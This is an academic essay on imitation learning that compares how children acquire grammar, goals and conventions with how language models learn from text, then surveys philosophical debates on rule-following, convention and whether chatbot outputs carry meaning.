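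In *A Review of B. F. Skinner's Verbal Behavior*, Chomsky (1959) objected that "reinforcement" loses its meaning outside the laboratory. In experiments with rats it is a food pellet, but Skinner's book also applies the word to a child's pleasure in sounding like an aeroplane and a writer's prospect of reaching readers centuries later. If anything a person likes or hopes for can count as reinforcement, the claim that people learn what is reinforced rules nothing out.

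Chomsky's other objection was that practice doesn't explain how people handle new sentences. It may explain why a student says "Paris" on hearing "capital of France", but not how the student makes a sensible guess when first asked about "the seat of the French government". A behaviourist could say that the student generalises from similar questions, but this names the step without explaining how the student gets it right. Chomsky argued that new sentences need not resemble familiar ones in any simple way, and that sentences which look alike can work differently. "Struggling artists can be a nuisance" and "marking papers can be a nuisance" follow the same pattern of words, but if "can be" is replaced with "is" or "are", the first sentence needs "are" and the second needs "is". A learner that relied on the surface pattern would get one of them wrong.

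Chomsky thought it beyond question that children pick up a good deal of language by casual observation and imitation. He gave the example of immigrants' children who become fluent by playing in the street, without anyone carefully rewarding their efforts. But he thought Skinner's account left out the learner's own contribution. In his view, the child uses abilities that may be largely innate to work out a grammar, a system of rules that generates sentences.

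Susan Ervin-Tripp studied five children in 1964, and Kemp and Dale studied 30 in 1973. Neither study found that children's repetitions of adults were more advanced than the sentences they made up themselves, as one might expect them to be if children learned grammar by repeating adults. Other researchers, however, had the impression that the repetitions were more advanced.

Those studies looked for learning in what children repeat, but the psychologist Albert Bandura thought that most of the learning takes place while people watch and listen. In a 1989 chapter that circulates as *Bandura Theory* (2015), he gives the examples "The dog is being petted" and "the window was opened", which describe different things but are both in the passive. A child who extracts the rule from such examples can then say "The tortoise was found" without having heard it. Bandura called this abstract modelling and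 distinguished it from mimicry. In an encyclopedia article, *Observational Learning*, he extends the idea to moral standards. Someone who sees others apply one standard to several conflicts can apply it to a new one. He accepted that some activities, such as driving a car, leave little room for improvisation, so people copy them more or less as they are.

Bandura also distinguished learning a behaviour from performing it. People learn many behaviours that they don't perform, because they have seen them end badly for others or because they disapprove of them. A boy may learn from his uncle how to swear but not do it in front of his grandmother. Behavioural cloning doesn't make this distinction, because it trains a model to match how often people do each thing in each context.

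Chomsky could fairly have answered that "extracting the rule" explains no more than "generalisation" did. Bandura partly explains how children extract the rule by describing the help they get. Parents use short, simple sentences about what is happening at the time. They also expand what the child has said, so they might answer "doggy bed" with "Yes, the doggy is in his bed." In experiments by Nelson, adults recast children's sentences into more advanced forms that the children lacked, and the children learned those forms. Hart and Risley studied young children with limited language who could get attractive things by asking in fuller sentences, which an adult modelled if necessary. The children kept using the fuller sentences in other settings, even after simpler ones would have worked.

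This evidence suggests that children learn more from an example when it fits what they are already trying to say. It doesn't explain how they use examples to work out the rule that distinguishes "struggling artists" from "marking papers".

Language models are relevant to this dispute because they learn grammar from huge numbers of examples. Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023), in *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation*, note that the models' syntax is accurate, and suggest that finding patterns in large amounts of text may be enough to learn many features of language. Steven Piantadosi went further in a 2023 paper, arguing that modern language models refute Chomsky's approach. The models do count against the idea that only a learner built specially for grammar could acquire it from examples. But Chomsky himself speculated in 1959 that the brain might take in Chinese sentences and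 produce the rules of Chinese grammar, by an induction "of apparently fantastic complexity and suddenness". Training a language model does something similar, but gradually. Chomsky's point about the learner's contribution also still holds, because examples alone do not determine which rule a learner adopts.

We can learn little about how a child learns grammar from a model that learns it from trillions of tokens, because the child hears far less speech. Bandura thought it difficult to teach children new forms through speech alone, because they need to understand what the words refer to. *The Limitations of Large Language Models for Understanding Human Language and Cognition* likewise emphasises that gesture and pragmatic knowledge (how people use language for their purposes) help children build their grammars before they can produce complex sentences. A model trained on text learns without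 gesture or pragmatic knowledge to help it, and perhaps the quantity of text makes up for this.

### Experiments on extracting a rule

For a long time, the best-known evidence that people extract rules early in life was a 1999 experiment by Gary Marcus and colleagues. Each seven-month-old infant listened for two minutes to three-syllable sequences that all followed one pattern, either ABB ("ga ti ti") or ABA ("ga ti ga"). The infants then heard sequences of both kinds made of new syllables, such as "wo fe fe" and "wo fe wo". Fifteen of the 16 infants listened longer to the sequences that broke the pattern they had heard, on average by 40%. Because the syllables were new, the infants could not have told the two kinds apart just by remembering the earlier sequences.

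Marcus argued that certain simple neural networks could not learn such patterns, because they cannot represent a variable that stands for any syllable. The infants in the experiment therefore seemed to do something these networks could not.

*ManyBabies 3* (Visser, Geambasu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment in 30 laboratories. It tested 839 infants aged five to twelve months and included 650 in the main analysis. Their looking times did not differ reliably between sequences that followed the pattern and sequences that broke it, and a Bayesian analysis gave strong evidence of no effect. Age, hearing one language or several, and the method of measuring attention made no significant difference. Of the 31 samples, 30 showed no evidence of rule learning.

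The replication was not an exact repetition, because the researchers had designed new syllables to suit infants from several language backgrounds. Looking times are also an indirect measure, since an infant could notice a pattern without looking longer when it changes. Still, an ability as general as the one Marcus and colleagues described should not depend on a particular set of syllables. Older children clearly learn rules, but the original experiment no longer gives much reason to think that infants can learn one from two minutes of listening, or that they differ from neural networks in this respect.

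*Imitation as a mechanism in cognitive development* reports better evidence from American and Chinese four-year-olds. An adult picked up objects one at a time, weighed each in the hand and sorted them into bins by weight. Children who watched this went on to sort objects by weight themselves. In one control group, the adult weighed the objects without sorting them, and the children did little sorting by weight. In another, the objects were already sorted, and the adult took each one out of its bin, weighed it and put it back. These children saw nearly the same movements and the same final arrangement as the children who learned to sort by weight, but they did not learn to do so. The paper concludes that the children who learned did so by perceiving and imitating the adult's goal-directed sorting.

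### Movements, results and intentions

Suppose a girl watches her father struggle with a jar of jam. He taps the lid on the worktop, wraps it in a tea towel and twists. She could copy his movements, whether or not they open the jar. She could copy only the result, which psychologists call emulation, and loosen the lid another way, such as by running it under hot water. If he gives up, she could still copy what he intended and open the jar, though she never saw him do it.

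When a demonstration succeeds, it is often hard to tell whether a child is copying the adult's movements or the result the adult intended. In *Understanding the intentions of others* (1995), Andrew Meltzoff separated the two by showing 18-month-olds an adult who tried to do something with each of five toys and failed. For example, the adult tried to pull apart a small dumbbell, but a hand slipped off the end each time. When the infants were given the toys, they completed about four of the five acts on average, about as many as infants who had watched the adult succeed. Infants who had seen no demonstration, or had only seen the adult handle the toys, completed fewer than two.

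Meltzoff tested whether the failed attempts had only shown the infants where to pull, using a mechanical device whose pincers slipped off the dumbbell in the same way as the adult's hand. Only 10% of the infants who watched the device pulled the dumbbell apart, compared with 60% of those who watched a person. This makes it more likely that the infants were responding to what the person was trying to do.

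A behavioural cloner trained on this adult would learn to let its hand slip. The infants did better than the adult because they copied the aim and ignored the mistake. Next-token training can also reward a learner for working out what a writer is trying to do, but not for correcting a mistake the writer left in. Yiu and colleagues note that children tend to discard failed attempts and inefficient actions when they learn a skill from others, and suggest testing whether large models do the same.

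*Rational imitation in preverbal infants* (Gergely, Bekkering and Király, 2002) reported an even subtler form of selection. Fourteen-month-olds watched an adult turn on a lamp by touching it with her forehead. Some saw her do this while holding a blanket around herself with both hands, and others saw her do it with her hands free on the table. A week later, 9 of the 13 infants who had seen free hands (69%) used their own foreheads, compared with 3 of the 14 who had seen occupied hands (21%). The researchers proposed that infants assumed the adult with free hands had a reason to use her head, but understood that the adult holding the blanket had no choice, so they could use their own free hands instead.

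Later experiments favour simpler explanations. An infant has to lean on the table with both hands to touch a lamp with the forehead, and the adult with free hands was in roughly that position. Paulus and colleagues (2011) tested 95 infants in five conditions, varying whether the adult's action was efficient and whether it matched something the infants could do with their own bodies. The match mattered more than efficiency. Beisert and colleagues (2012) suspected that the blanket had distracted the infants. When they changed how noticeable the surroundings were in the two original conditions, the results were the opposite of what the rational explanation predicts.

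So infants' selective copying does not always show that they have considered someone's reasons. Similarly, when a language model repeats one part of an example and omits another, its choice may look sensible even if it depends only on which words were prominent or easy to continue.

### Copying steps that have no effect

Children also copy plainly useless actions, more than chimpanzees do. In 2005, Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten showed young chimpanzees at an African sanctuary and three- and four-year-old children how to get a reward out of a puzzle box with a stick. The demonstrator first pushed the stick into a hole in the top, which had no effect on the reward, and then used another opening to get the reward out. When the box was opaque, neither group could see that the first step was useless, and both copied it. When the box was transparent, the chimpanzees mostly skipped that step,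 but the children kept copying it.

If the aim is only to get the reward, the chimpanzees did better. They copied the whole sequence when they couldn't see which steps mattered, and skipped the unnecessary ones when they could. Horner and Whiten suggested that the children may be more susceptible to cultural conventions. A child watching an adult carefully perform a series of steps might reasonably think that this is how people do it here.

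Another possibility is that children wrongly believe the useless steps are necessary. Lyons, Young and Keil found in 2007 that children kept copying such steps even after being told to leave out anything unnecessary, which is hard to explain as a wish to conform. But Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy reported in 2013 that children protested when a puppet omitted useless steps, particularly if an adult had presented the sequence as customary. This suggests that the children saw the steps as a rule for everyone. Both explanations may be right, for different children or different tasks.

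Copying useless steps is often the appropriate response. At a Japanese tea ceremony, a guest turns the bowl before drinking. This has no effect on the tea, but a guest who skipped it to save time would have misunderstood the occasion. A newcomer has to copy such a custom before knowing what purpose it has, if any.

Faithful copying also has a drawback, as Yiu and colleagues point out. Someone who copies a procedure without understanding why it works can't adapt it when circumstances change. A new employee who sees a colleague tap a card reader twice may not know whether this is a company habit or a workaround for a fault in that reader. Other people's reactions help the employee tell which it is, because people complain when someone breaks a custom but rarely when someone skips a step that did nothing.

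### Taking the speaker's place

A father holds out his hand to his daughter Mia, who has a spoon, and says, "Give it to me." Later he has the spoon and she wants it. If Mia says "Give it to me," she repeats his words exactly, but now she is the speaker, he is the person addressed, and "me" means Mia. The psychologist Michael Tomasello calls this role-reversal imitation. In *The Cultural Origins of Human Cognition* (1999), he argues that a child learns to use a word or phrase by using it towards an adult in the way the adult used it towards her. To do that, she has to understand what the adult was doing with the words and then take the adult's place.

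Some children imitate adults without making the reversal. A toddler who wants to be picked up may hold out his arms and say "Pick you up," because that is roughly what adults say when they lift him. He has copied an adult's words in the right situation, but "you" now refers to the wrong person.

In 2005, Carpenter, Tomasello and Striano looked for role reversal in infants' actions. In one version of the task, an adult did something to the child's body, and the researchers watched whether the child did the same to the adult. Many infants reversed roles at both 12 and 18 months, but the younger ones had more trouble when the exchange involved an object. Among the 18-month-olds, those who reversed roles more also tended to have better language. This fits Tomasello's theory, though a correlation does not show that one ability produces the other.

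A language model can learn to reverse pronouns without taking part in a conversation, because its training text includes both sides of many dialogues. Anna might say "give it to me" to Ben on one page, and Ben might say it to Anna on another. Language models now rarely confuse "you" and "me", so they can learn this part of role reversal by imitation.

Speakers who reuse someone else's words also have to check whether those words are true of themselves. The model that promised to deliver vending-machine goods in a navy blazer used "I" grammatically, but "I" referred to a program, which has no body and can't wear a blazer. Children learn a good deal about themselves outside conversation. A child who promised to tidy a shelf would notice if she couldn't reach it. A model can learn about itself only from its training and its context, and most of its training text was written by people with bodies.

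### Finding a new use for a teapot

Yiu and colleagues regard language models as a cultural technology, comparable to writing, print and libraries, that gives people access to what others already know. They distinguish imitation, which passes knowledge on, from innovation, which produces new knowledge through contact with the world. They allow that imitation can include small steps beyond what one has seen. For example, someone who knows that a two-foot ladder reaches one shelf can infer that a taller ladder will reach a higher one. But they expected models to have trouble with steps that require a new causal idea.

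The researchers tested this with everyday objects. In one problem, a person has to draw a circle without a compass and can choose a ruler, a teapot with a round base or a stove. People associate the ruler with a compass, but the teapot works because one can draw round its base. To measure imitation, the researchers used a separate task in which they asked which object goes best with a compass, and the expected answer was the ruler. They tested 42 children aged three to seven, 30 adults and five language models, and gave each model every problem six times with the options in different orders.

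| | Chose the associated object when asked what goes best | Chose the object that would work |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 84.9% | 95.7% |
| Children | 88.4% | 85.2% |
| GPT-4 | 83.3% | 75.9% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 73.1% | 58.9% |
| Claude | 69.9% | 58.2% |
| FLAN-T5 | 74.8% | 45.7% |
| text-davinci-003 | 59.9% | 8.9% |

Random choices would be right a third of the time, so text-davinci-003 was not guessing on the second task. It must have chosen one of the wrong objects more often than chance, most likely the associated one. The children had seen animations of the problems, but Yiu and colleagues report from ongoing work that children can also do the task from a text description.

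The models in the table all date from 2023 or earlier, and results were already changing quickly then. A May 2023 version, *Imitation versus Innovation*, did not include GPT-4 and described the models as much less capable than both adults and children. By October, GPT-4 was only 9.3 percentage points behind the children. Combining the two published standard errors puts the rough 95% confidence interval for this gap at about −1 to 20 points, so the experiment does not clearly show that GPT-4 was worse than the children. The gap of nearly 20 points between GPT-4 and the adults is much too large to be due to chance.

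Whether the teapot problem requires innovation depends on the model's training text. People often trace around cups, coins and plates, and have written about it in craft books and school worksheets. A model that chose the teapot might be extending these examples, as one extends the example of the ladder. To find out, researchers would have to search the training text for each solution, as Davydov and colleagues did for other outputs. The test of "imitation" is also questionable, because a person can associate rulers with compasses without copying anyone.

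Most of the models had also been trained further with human feedback, so the table cannot show what imitation alone teaches. Yiu and colleagues say it is unclear whether GPT-4's better results came from this feedback or from training on images. FLAN-T5 may come closest to a test of imitation alone, because it learned from text and example responses without reinforcement learning. It chose the working object more often than chance but much less often than the children did, although it was also a much smaller model than GPT-4.

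Existing text can offer less help with another of their tasks. A "blicket detector" is a machine that lights up when certain blocks, called blickets, are put on it. Some machines need only one blicket, while others need two together. Suppose a child finds that neither a red block nor a blue block lights up the machine by itself, but the two together do. She can conclude that this machine needs two blickets. If a green block then does nothing by itself, she can't rule it out as a blicket, as she could on a machine that needs only one.

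Four-year-olds who were free to experiment worked out how such machines operate. The researchers described the children's trials in words to several language models, including ChatGPT and LaMDA, and asked which blocks were blickets. The models did not find the general principle. Two reinforcement learning programs, which could learn by acting, also did far worse than the children. The comparison is a little unfair to the language models, because they received descriptions of trials that someone else had chosen. A child can try whichever block would resolve her uncertainty, and she knows that she chose it herself.

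These tests get harder to interpret as they become better known. Yiu and colleagues found that some models cited the laboratory's published articles on blicket detectors in their answers. A later model could therefore do well because its training text described the test, unless experimenters changed the machine's rules as well as the names of the blocks.

GX-Chen and colleagues tested later models on a text version of the task in *Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases* (2025). The models reliably worked out how a machine operated when it needed only one blicket, but struggled when it needed two, even when the evidence was equally good. Adults have a similar bias, while children are more willing to consider that a machine needs two. The models may have acquired this bias from text that adults wrote, which would fit Yiu and colleagues' view of them as imitators. But the bias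 became much weaker when the researchers had the models generate several hypotheses and eliminate those that the trials contradicted, which let them use evidence they had otherwise overlooked.

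## Rules, conventions and intentions in the philosophy of language

A child can check her guess with a blicket detector, which either lights up or stays dark. People learn most of what they know about how to talk without such a machine. Someone who has read a few dozen condolence letters and now has to write one can only go on in what seems to her the same way. Philosophers have asked what makes one way of going on correct and another a mistake, and whether a system that goes on correctly is thereby telling anyone anything.

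### What makes a continuation correct

In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein imagines a teacher who trains a pupil to write the series 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. The pupil gets it right up to 1,000 and then writes 1,004, 1,008, 1,012. When the teacher objects, the pupil insists that he is going on in the same way. He is following a rule of a sort, adding 2 up to 1,000 and 4 after that, and all the teacher's examples fit it. The teacher can state her own rule, but the pupil may apply her words oddly too.

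Saul Kripke gave the problem its best-known form in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Suppose a woman has never added numbers as large as 57. Asked for 68 + 57, she answers 125. A sceptic tells her that by "plus" she has always meant "quus", which works like this:

$$x \text{ quus } y = \begin{cases} x+y & \text{if } x, y < 57,\\ 5 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

If so, she should have answered 5 to be consistent with her past use. All her earlier sums fit both rules. Nobody believes the sceptic, but it is hard to say what makes him wrong.

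Machine learning has a practical version of this problem. In Chu and colleagues' card game, the model that went on counting the jack as 10 was following a rule that fitted all its training examples. We can call it the wrong rule because we know which one the experimenters meant. Kripke's sceptic asks what makes it true that they meant that rule. Their past examples don't settle it, and neither does a sentence in their heads, since they could interpret that sentence in more than one way.

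Kripke raises two objections to the natural answer that the woman was disposed to say 125 all along, had anyone asked. First, people's dispositions are limited, because some numbers are too long for anyone to add in a lifetime. Second, people are disposed to make mistakes. If meaning were just disposition, someone who regularly forgets to carry would be computing some other function perfectly instead of adding badly.

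The objection about mistakes applies directly to imitation. The human distribution $h(y \mid x)$ describes what people are disposed to say, including the passer-by's wrong directions, without marking them as wrong. A learner could match it exactly and still be unable to tell a mistake from an unusual but good reply.

On Kripke's reading of Wittgenstein, the distinction between right and wrong answers comes from other people. A community counts someone as adding if her answers agree with theirs often enough, and it corrects her when they don't. Critics reply that a whole community could forget to carry when adding, and that its agreement would not make its sums right. This objection is strong for arithmetic but much weaker for greetings and condolences, because if everyone in a community accepts a greeting, there is little left for them to be wrong about. The objection is similarly weak for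 most questions of appropriateness, if an appropriate response is one that the people concerned would accept.

### Patterns that people reproduce

David Lewis's *Convention* (1969) explains conventions by what people expect of one another. People in a country drive on the left because they expect others to, and they would switch if the others switched. Ruth Millikan's "Language Conventions Made Simple" (1998) gives a less demanding account, in which a convention is a pattern that people reproduce because of the weight of precedent. People reproduce a pattern when they take its form from earlier instances, so that the new instance would have been different if the earlier ones had been. The condition about precedent excludes patterns that people copy because they work. An apprentice may learn to hold a hammer near the end of its handle by copying someone, but she would keep that grip even without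 the precedent because it drives nails better. People begin a letter to the tax office with "Dear" because earlier letters began that way. They needn't have any expectations about what the tax office would otherwise do, or even realise that they are following a convention.

Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, sets out an argument based on Lewis that chatbots follow no conventions, because following one requires being able to do otherwise and they can't. Millikan's definition has no such requirement. A model begins letters with "Dear" because of precedent, and would begin them with "Esteemed" if the letters it was trained on had begun that way. On her account it therefore reproduces the convention, whatever else it lacks.

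Millikan's definition alone doesn't refute the sceptic, since Wittgenstein's pupil also claims to be reproducing a pattern. In an earlier paper, on hoverflies, she answered Kripke by asking which rule explains past success. Male hoverflies chase females along an efficient course. A strange rule that matches this course until today and then diverges fits the record equally well, but its extra clause played no part in helping the flies' ancestors to mate. By the same reasoning, the "otherwise 5" in quus did nothing to make anyone's past sums useful. This seems to me the best answer available for behaviour with a clear measure of success. It helps less with customs, where success largely means that other people go along.

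Leibo and colleagues adopt Millikan's definition and add an account of the individual. They model a person as having something like a language model in the brain, which takes the sequence of events so far and samples a likely continuation. They offer this as a useful model, without claiming that it describes how people really are. In this model, a mourner continues the pattern of what someone like her says at a funeral.

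A likely continuation is not always acceptable, so something else must determine which continuations are appropriate. On one account, behaviour is normative when a widely shared, conventional pattern of approval encourages it or discourages its opposite. This involves two conventions, one in what people do and another in how people react. If most of an office takes the left-hand lift out of habit and nobody minds when a visitor takes the other one, the habit is a convention but not a norm. Pushing into the queue for the lift breaks a norm, because people glare at anyone who does it.

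The sceptic can raise the same doubt about disapproval, since people have shown it only a finite number of times and many strange rules fit all those cases. In practice, people mostly extend the pattern of disapproval in the same way, so a newcomer who extends it differently soon finds out. Wittgenstein thought explanation ends in roughly this kind of agreement. An imitator therefore needs to extend patterns much as people do, and to be corrected where it doesn't, but it doesn't need a proof of which rule is right.

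### Whether text contains enough correction

Wittgenstein connected a word's meaning with its use in people's activities, such as building, buying and consoling. In *Large Language Models and the Patterns of Human Language Use*, Durt, Froese and Fuchs argue that a body of text reflects this use only in part, and with distortions, which is a reason to doubt that imitating text can yield appropriate responses.

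Text records some norms more fully than others. People write down many of their rules in laws, etiquette columns and forum guidelines, all of which a text-only learner can read. Leibo and colleagues distinguish these from implicit norms, which nobody can state in a standard form, such as how close to stand to someone in conversation. People enforce that norm by stepping back. Novels mention it occasionally, but a learner would get only a vague idea of the distance from them. Written conversation also has implicit norms, such as how warmly to answer a stranger, but people often enforce these in writing, with a cooler reply or a change of subject. Text should therefore teach the norms of written conversation much better than norms about physical distance.

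Some corrections never appear in the text a learner imitates. A moderator may delete an offensive post, so the learner sees neither the post nor the objection, or a husband may quietly stop his wife from sending a tactless letter. But children also learn to speak with patchy correction. Roger Brown and Camille Hanlon reported in 1970 that parents' approval depended on whether a child's statement was true, and hardly at all on whether it was grammatical.

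How an imitator uses the corrections is a more serious problem. Suppose a forum thread contains a cruel joke followed by ten complaints. Next-token training makes the model more likely to produce the joke in that context and to produce complaints after such a joke. The loss does not require the model to use what it has learned about the complaints to avoid making the joke. Leibo and colleagues compare a socially adept person to a moderator of her own speech, who stops an inappropriate remark before she makes it. An imitator inherits whatever restraint the writers exercised, but its training does not reward any further restraint.

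I suspect that text contains enough examples of people correcting each other for a large model to predict fairly well what people will object to in written conversation. Imitation alone leaves much of this ability unused, but training on feedback can draw on it. Someone could test this by comparing how often a base model writes a certain kind of reply with how strongly it then predicts a complaint. If the model often writes replies to which it predicts objections, that would show it has learned the norm but hasn't learned to follow it.

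### Recognising what a speaker means

Even if the imitator finds the reply that people would accept, whether it has communicated is a separate question. Most discussions of that question start from Paul Grice's article "Meaning" (1957). To adapt one of his examples, a tenant leaves a photograph of a broken fence where his landlord will find it. The landlord learns about the fence from the photograph, no matter who left it or why. If the tenant instead draws a fence with a gap in it and gives him the drawing, the landlord learns about the fence only by working out what the tenant is trying to tell him. Grice held that the tenant means something only in the second case, because there he intends the landlord to believe that the fence is broken and to form that belief by recognising this intention.

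In "Logic and Conversation" (1975), Grice described how a hearer gets from a speaker's words to his intention. The hearer assumes that the speaker is cooperating, which includes saying what he believes, giving enough information and keeping to the point. When Anna invites Ben to the quiz and he says "I have to work", she can reason as follows. His remark is about his job and doesn't literally answer her. He is presumably cooperating, so the remark must be relevant to the invitation, and it would be if his work clashed with the quiz. He knows she can work this out and has done nothing to stop her. So he means that he isn't coming. Anna needn't go through these steps consciously, but Grice required that a hearer be able to work out the meaning this way.

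A language model might take the part of the hearer or the speaker, and there is some evidence from inside the models about the hearer's part. Kwon (2026), in *They Infer What You Meant*, examined six models' internal activity as they processed messages whose senders wanted either recognition for something or an evaluation of it. A simple classifier could identify from this activity which the sender wanted, including when the message only implied it. This also worked for base models, so imitation seems to be enough to produce the distinction. Yet three of the six models by default responded to the surface of the message, for example by criticising the code when someone shared a finished project. The classifier's success shows that the information was present in these three models, but they apparently failed to act on it, and so did only roughly half of what Grice's hearer does.

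The speaker's side of Grice's account looks harder for a chatbot to satisfy, because it requires an intention about the hearer's state of mind. The reader of a chatbot's reply still makes the usual inference. If the tortoise's owner receives "Going out now", she concludes that somebody is going out.

### Block's table of conversations

In "Psychologism and Behaviorism" (1981), Ned Block argued that a machine could give sensible replies without being intelligent. He imagined programmers listing every conversation that two parties could type in an hour and keeping those in which one party's contributions are sensible. When a judge types a line, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with it and returns the next line. For each later reply, it finds a conversation that begins with the whole exchange so far.

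Unlike a table of recorded replies, this table contains the tortoise message. Each reply also depends on the whole conversation so far, so the machine won't contradict itself unless a sensible person would. All its replies are acceptable by construction. Yet Block thought the machine had the intelligence of a toaster, and that any intelligence in its replies belonged to the programmers.

Block wanted to show that intelligence can't simply consist in being disposed to answer sensibly, and for that it is enough that we can coherently describe the machine. He knew that the machine's table could not exist, but thought this objection beside the point. Even if the judge had only 1,000 things to choose from at each turn, there would be $1{,}000^{30} = 10^{90}$ different conversations to store after 30 turns, and the observable universe contains only about $10^{80}$ atoms.

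If Block's argument works, it is about the concept of intelligence and gives little reason to be suspicious of machines that people can build. Stuart Shieber argued in 2007 that a machine of feasible size could not keep passing a long enough test by storing the answers, so a pass would be evidence of something better than storage. A model with a trillion parameters is vastly smaller than Block's table, so storage alone can't explain sensible replies across a wide range of conversations. The difference in size doesn't settle whether what the model does instead is intelligence.

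Another reply is that nobody could build the table without intelligence, since the programmers have to judge which conversations are sensible. Block agrees, but this makes the table a strange example of answers without a mind behind them. Somebody considered the message about the tortoise and chose an answer to it, so one could say that the programmers are communicating with the tortoise's owner after a long delay. A language model's answer isn't chosen by anyone in this way, so if it communicates something, we need another account of how it does so.

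### The octopus on the telegraph cable

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020) that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn meaning. In their story, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and exchange messages through an underwater cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it becomes very good at predicting how B will answer A. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering A itself.

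The octopus handles small talk well. B used to praise A's ideas, so when A describes a catapult she has invented for coconuts, the octopus can reply that it's a great idea. Then a bear attacks A, and she writes that she has only some sticks and asks what to do. The octopus doesn't know what bears or sticks are and has no useful reply. Bender and Koller conclude that its earlier success was superficial. They define meaning as the relation between expressions and what people intend to communicate with them, and those intentions are about things outside language.

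The story contains one claim about what the octopus can say and another about what it can mean. The first depends on how little the octopus has read. Bender and Koller tried a similar message on GPT-2, and its continuations were no help. But people have written a great deal about bears, and an octopus that had read all of it could send good advice to A. Current assistants can give such advice, though possibly not only because they were trained on more text. The octopus might still not know what a bear is, but the argument would no longer be a reason for A to expect a worse answer.

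Durt and colleagues use this to reassess several older arguments against artificial intelligence, which assumed that a machine's lack of understanding would sooner or later show in what it said. If producing language and understanding were so closely linked, the success of language models would be a reason to credit them with understanding. Durt and colleagues prefer to drop the assumption that the two are so closely linked.

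Other replies challenge the claim about meaning. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen point out that the octopus receives words with a history, and that such a history lets people refer to things they know almost nothing about. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (Hattiangadi and Schoubye, 2025) discusses a version of their example, in which Lucy reads on an unreliable website that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic and repeats this to her teacher. Her claim is false, because the proof was Gödel's, but it is still about Peano, even though she knows nothing else about him. A model that has picked up the name from text might refer to him in the same way. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that Lucy implicitly intends to use the name as the website did. Kripke had similarly pointed out that someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark isn't referring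 to the emperor.

Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill reply that a word's meaning lies in its relations to other words and concepts, which a system can learn from text. The best case for this is "and". Someone who accepts "A and B" exactly when she accepts both A and B seems to grasp the whole meaning of "and". Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that an electrical switch that lets current flow only when both inputs are on can have the same structure, yet it doesn't mean anything. The structure amounts to "and" only if A and B are already claims that could be true or false. I think they are right that structure alone doesn't give a switch meaning. It is less clear that the objection works against a system whose "and" is connected to hundreds of thousands of other words in the ways a speaker's is.

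### Meaningless text that people can use

Hattiangadi and Schoubye themselves argue that the words a language model produces have no literal meaning. They hold that words have a literal meaning on an occasion only if whoever produces them has the right intentions, and that language models have no such intentions.

To support the first premise, Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagine that Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for the flying animal, and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment. They could make her remark true by taking "bat" to mean the equipment, yet most people would judge that she said something false. Hattiangadi and Schoubye infer that her intention fixed the meaning. They extend the point to all words, in a way that recalls Wittgenstein. Any set of marks has infinitely many possible interpretations, and a speaker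 has to pick out one set of conventions. She can do so implicitly, without being able to state any of them.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye support the second premise by arguing that a model assigns "bat" the same number whichever kind of bat the text is about, and so loses the distinction between them. This is true only of the input. As Stone and Stojnić (2026) explain in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, later layers give each occurrence of a word its own vector based on the words around it, and there is good evidence that these vectors separate a word's senses. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could answer that the vectors are also open to many interpretations, but the sceptic could say the same of the activity in Sita's brain. Hattiangadi and Schoubye hold that her concept of a bat settles what she means, but Kripke asked what settles the meaning of something like a concept.

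Hattiangadi and Schoubye don't deny that a chatbot's output is useful. If an ant's trail in the sand happened to spell out a sentence about a bat, a passer-by could read it as English while knowing that the ant had said nothing. They call what the reader supplies "ersatz meaning". When someone asks a chatbot whether any mammals can fly and it mentions bats, she naturally takes the word to mean the animal, since that makes the answer relevant, and she learns something true. So on their view, a response can be acceptable to people even though, strictly speaking, it doesn't say anything.

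Mallory uses make-believe to reach a similar conclusion. If an actor stabs Caesar with a banana, the audience will imagine a dagger, whatever the banana's grower intended. In Mallory's view, a chatbot's words are "literally meaningless but fictionally meaningful", and users treat them as a prop in a game in which the bot is a speaker. People can learn real facts from such a game, just as they can find an Italian town after being told that it lies on the arch of the boot. When Joseph Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to his program ELIZA alone, he worried that she was deluded, but Mallory thinks she may have been playing along.

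That account of the secretary is kinder and perhaps more accurate. It is less convincing for someone who asks Siri for the capital of Burkina Faso and writes down "Ouagadougou", since she doesn't seem to be imagining anything. But Mallory, like Hattiangadi and Schoubye, doesn't challenge the appropriateness of the responses. He even requires any theory to allow that people can gain knowledge from chatbots.

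### Meaning through public language

Stone and Stojnić accept that chatbots may well lack communicative intentions, but they use human slips to argue that words can have meaning without them. A doctor means to remind his child about a school test but sends the message "Don't forget the test at 4pm" to a nurse, who gives a patient a test at four. The doctor didn't mean to tell the nurse anything, but she can fairly say that she followed his instructions. Similarly, a quiz contestant who means to say that cats belong to the family Felidae but says "rats" has said something false and loses the point. He didn't intend to use the word "rats", but it still had its usual meaning.

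On their account, which word someone has produced depends on how she came to produce it. A speaker's mental lexicon contains one entry for the "racket" used in tennis and another for the "racket" that neighbours complain about, each with its own history of transmission from speaker to speaker. The entry her brain selects determines which word she has produced, and therefore its public meaning. This also explains the case of Sita's bat without mentioning her intention. She said something false because she selected the word for the animal. Stone and Stojnić argue that a trained model selects among word senses in a comparable way, and that these senses trace back through its training text to the same public words, a connection with English that gusts of wind and ants lack.

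They compare a chatbot to a chess program. The program doesn't intend to follow the rules, but its output still counts as moves in chess because its designers built it to act in accordance with them. Nobody wrote the rules into a language model, which had to learn them from examples. The comparison therefore holds only if the model has learned the right rules, which is an empirical question like the one about Chu and colleagues' jack.

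Pronouns are harder, because "she" can refer to anyone. In "Phil tickled Stanley, and Liz poked him", "him" is Phil if Liz is retaliating, or Stanley if he was both tickled and poked. Stone and Stojnić argue that linguistic rules fix the reference once we know how the two halves of the sentence are connected. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would ask what makes one connection right when nobody intended either. To answer, Stone and Stojnić presumably have to look again at how the model produced the sentence, and that may not always settle the question.

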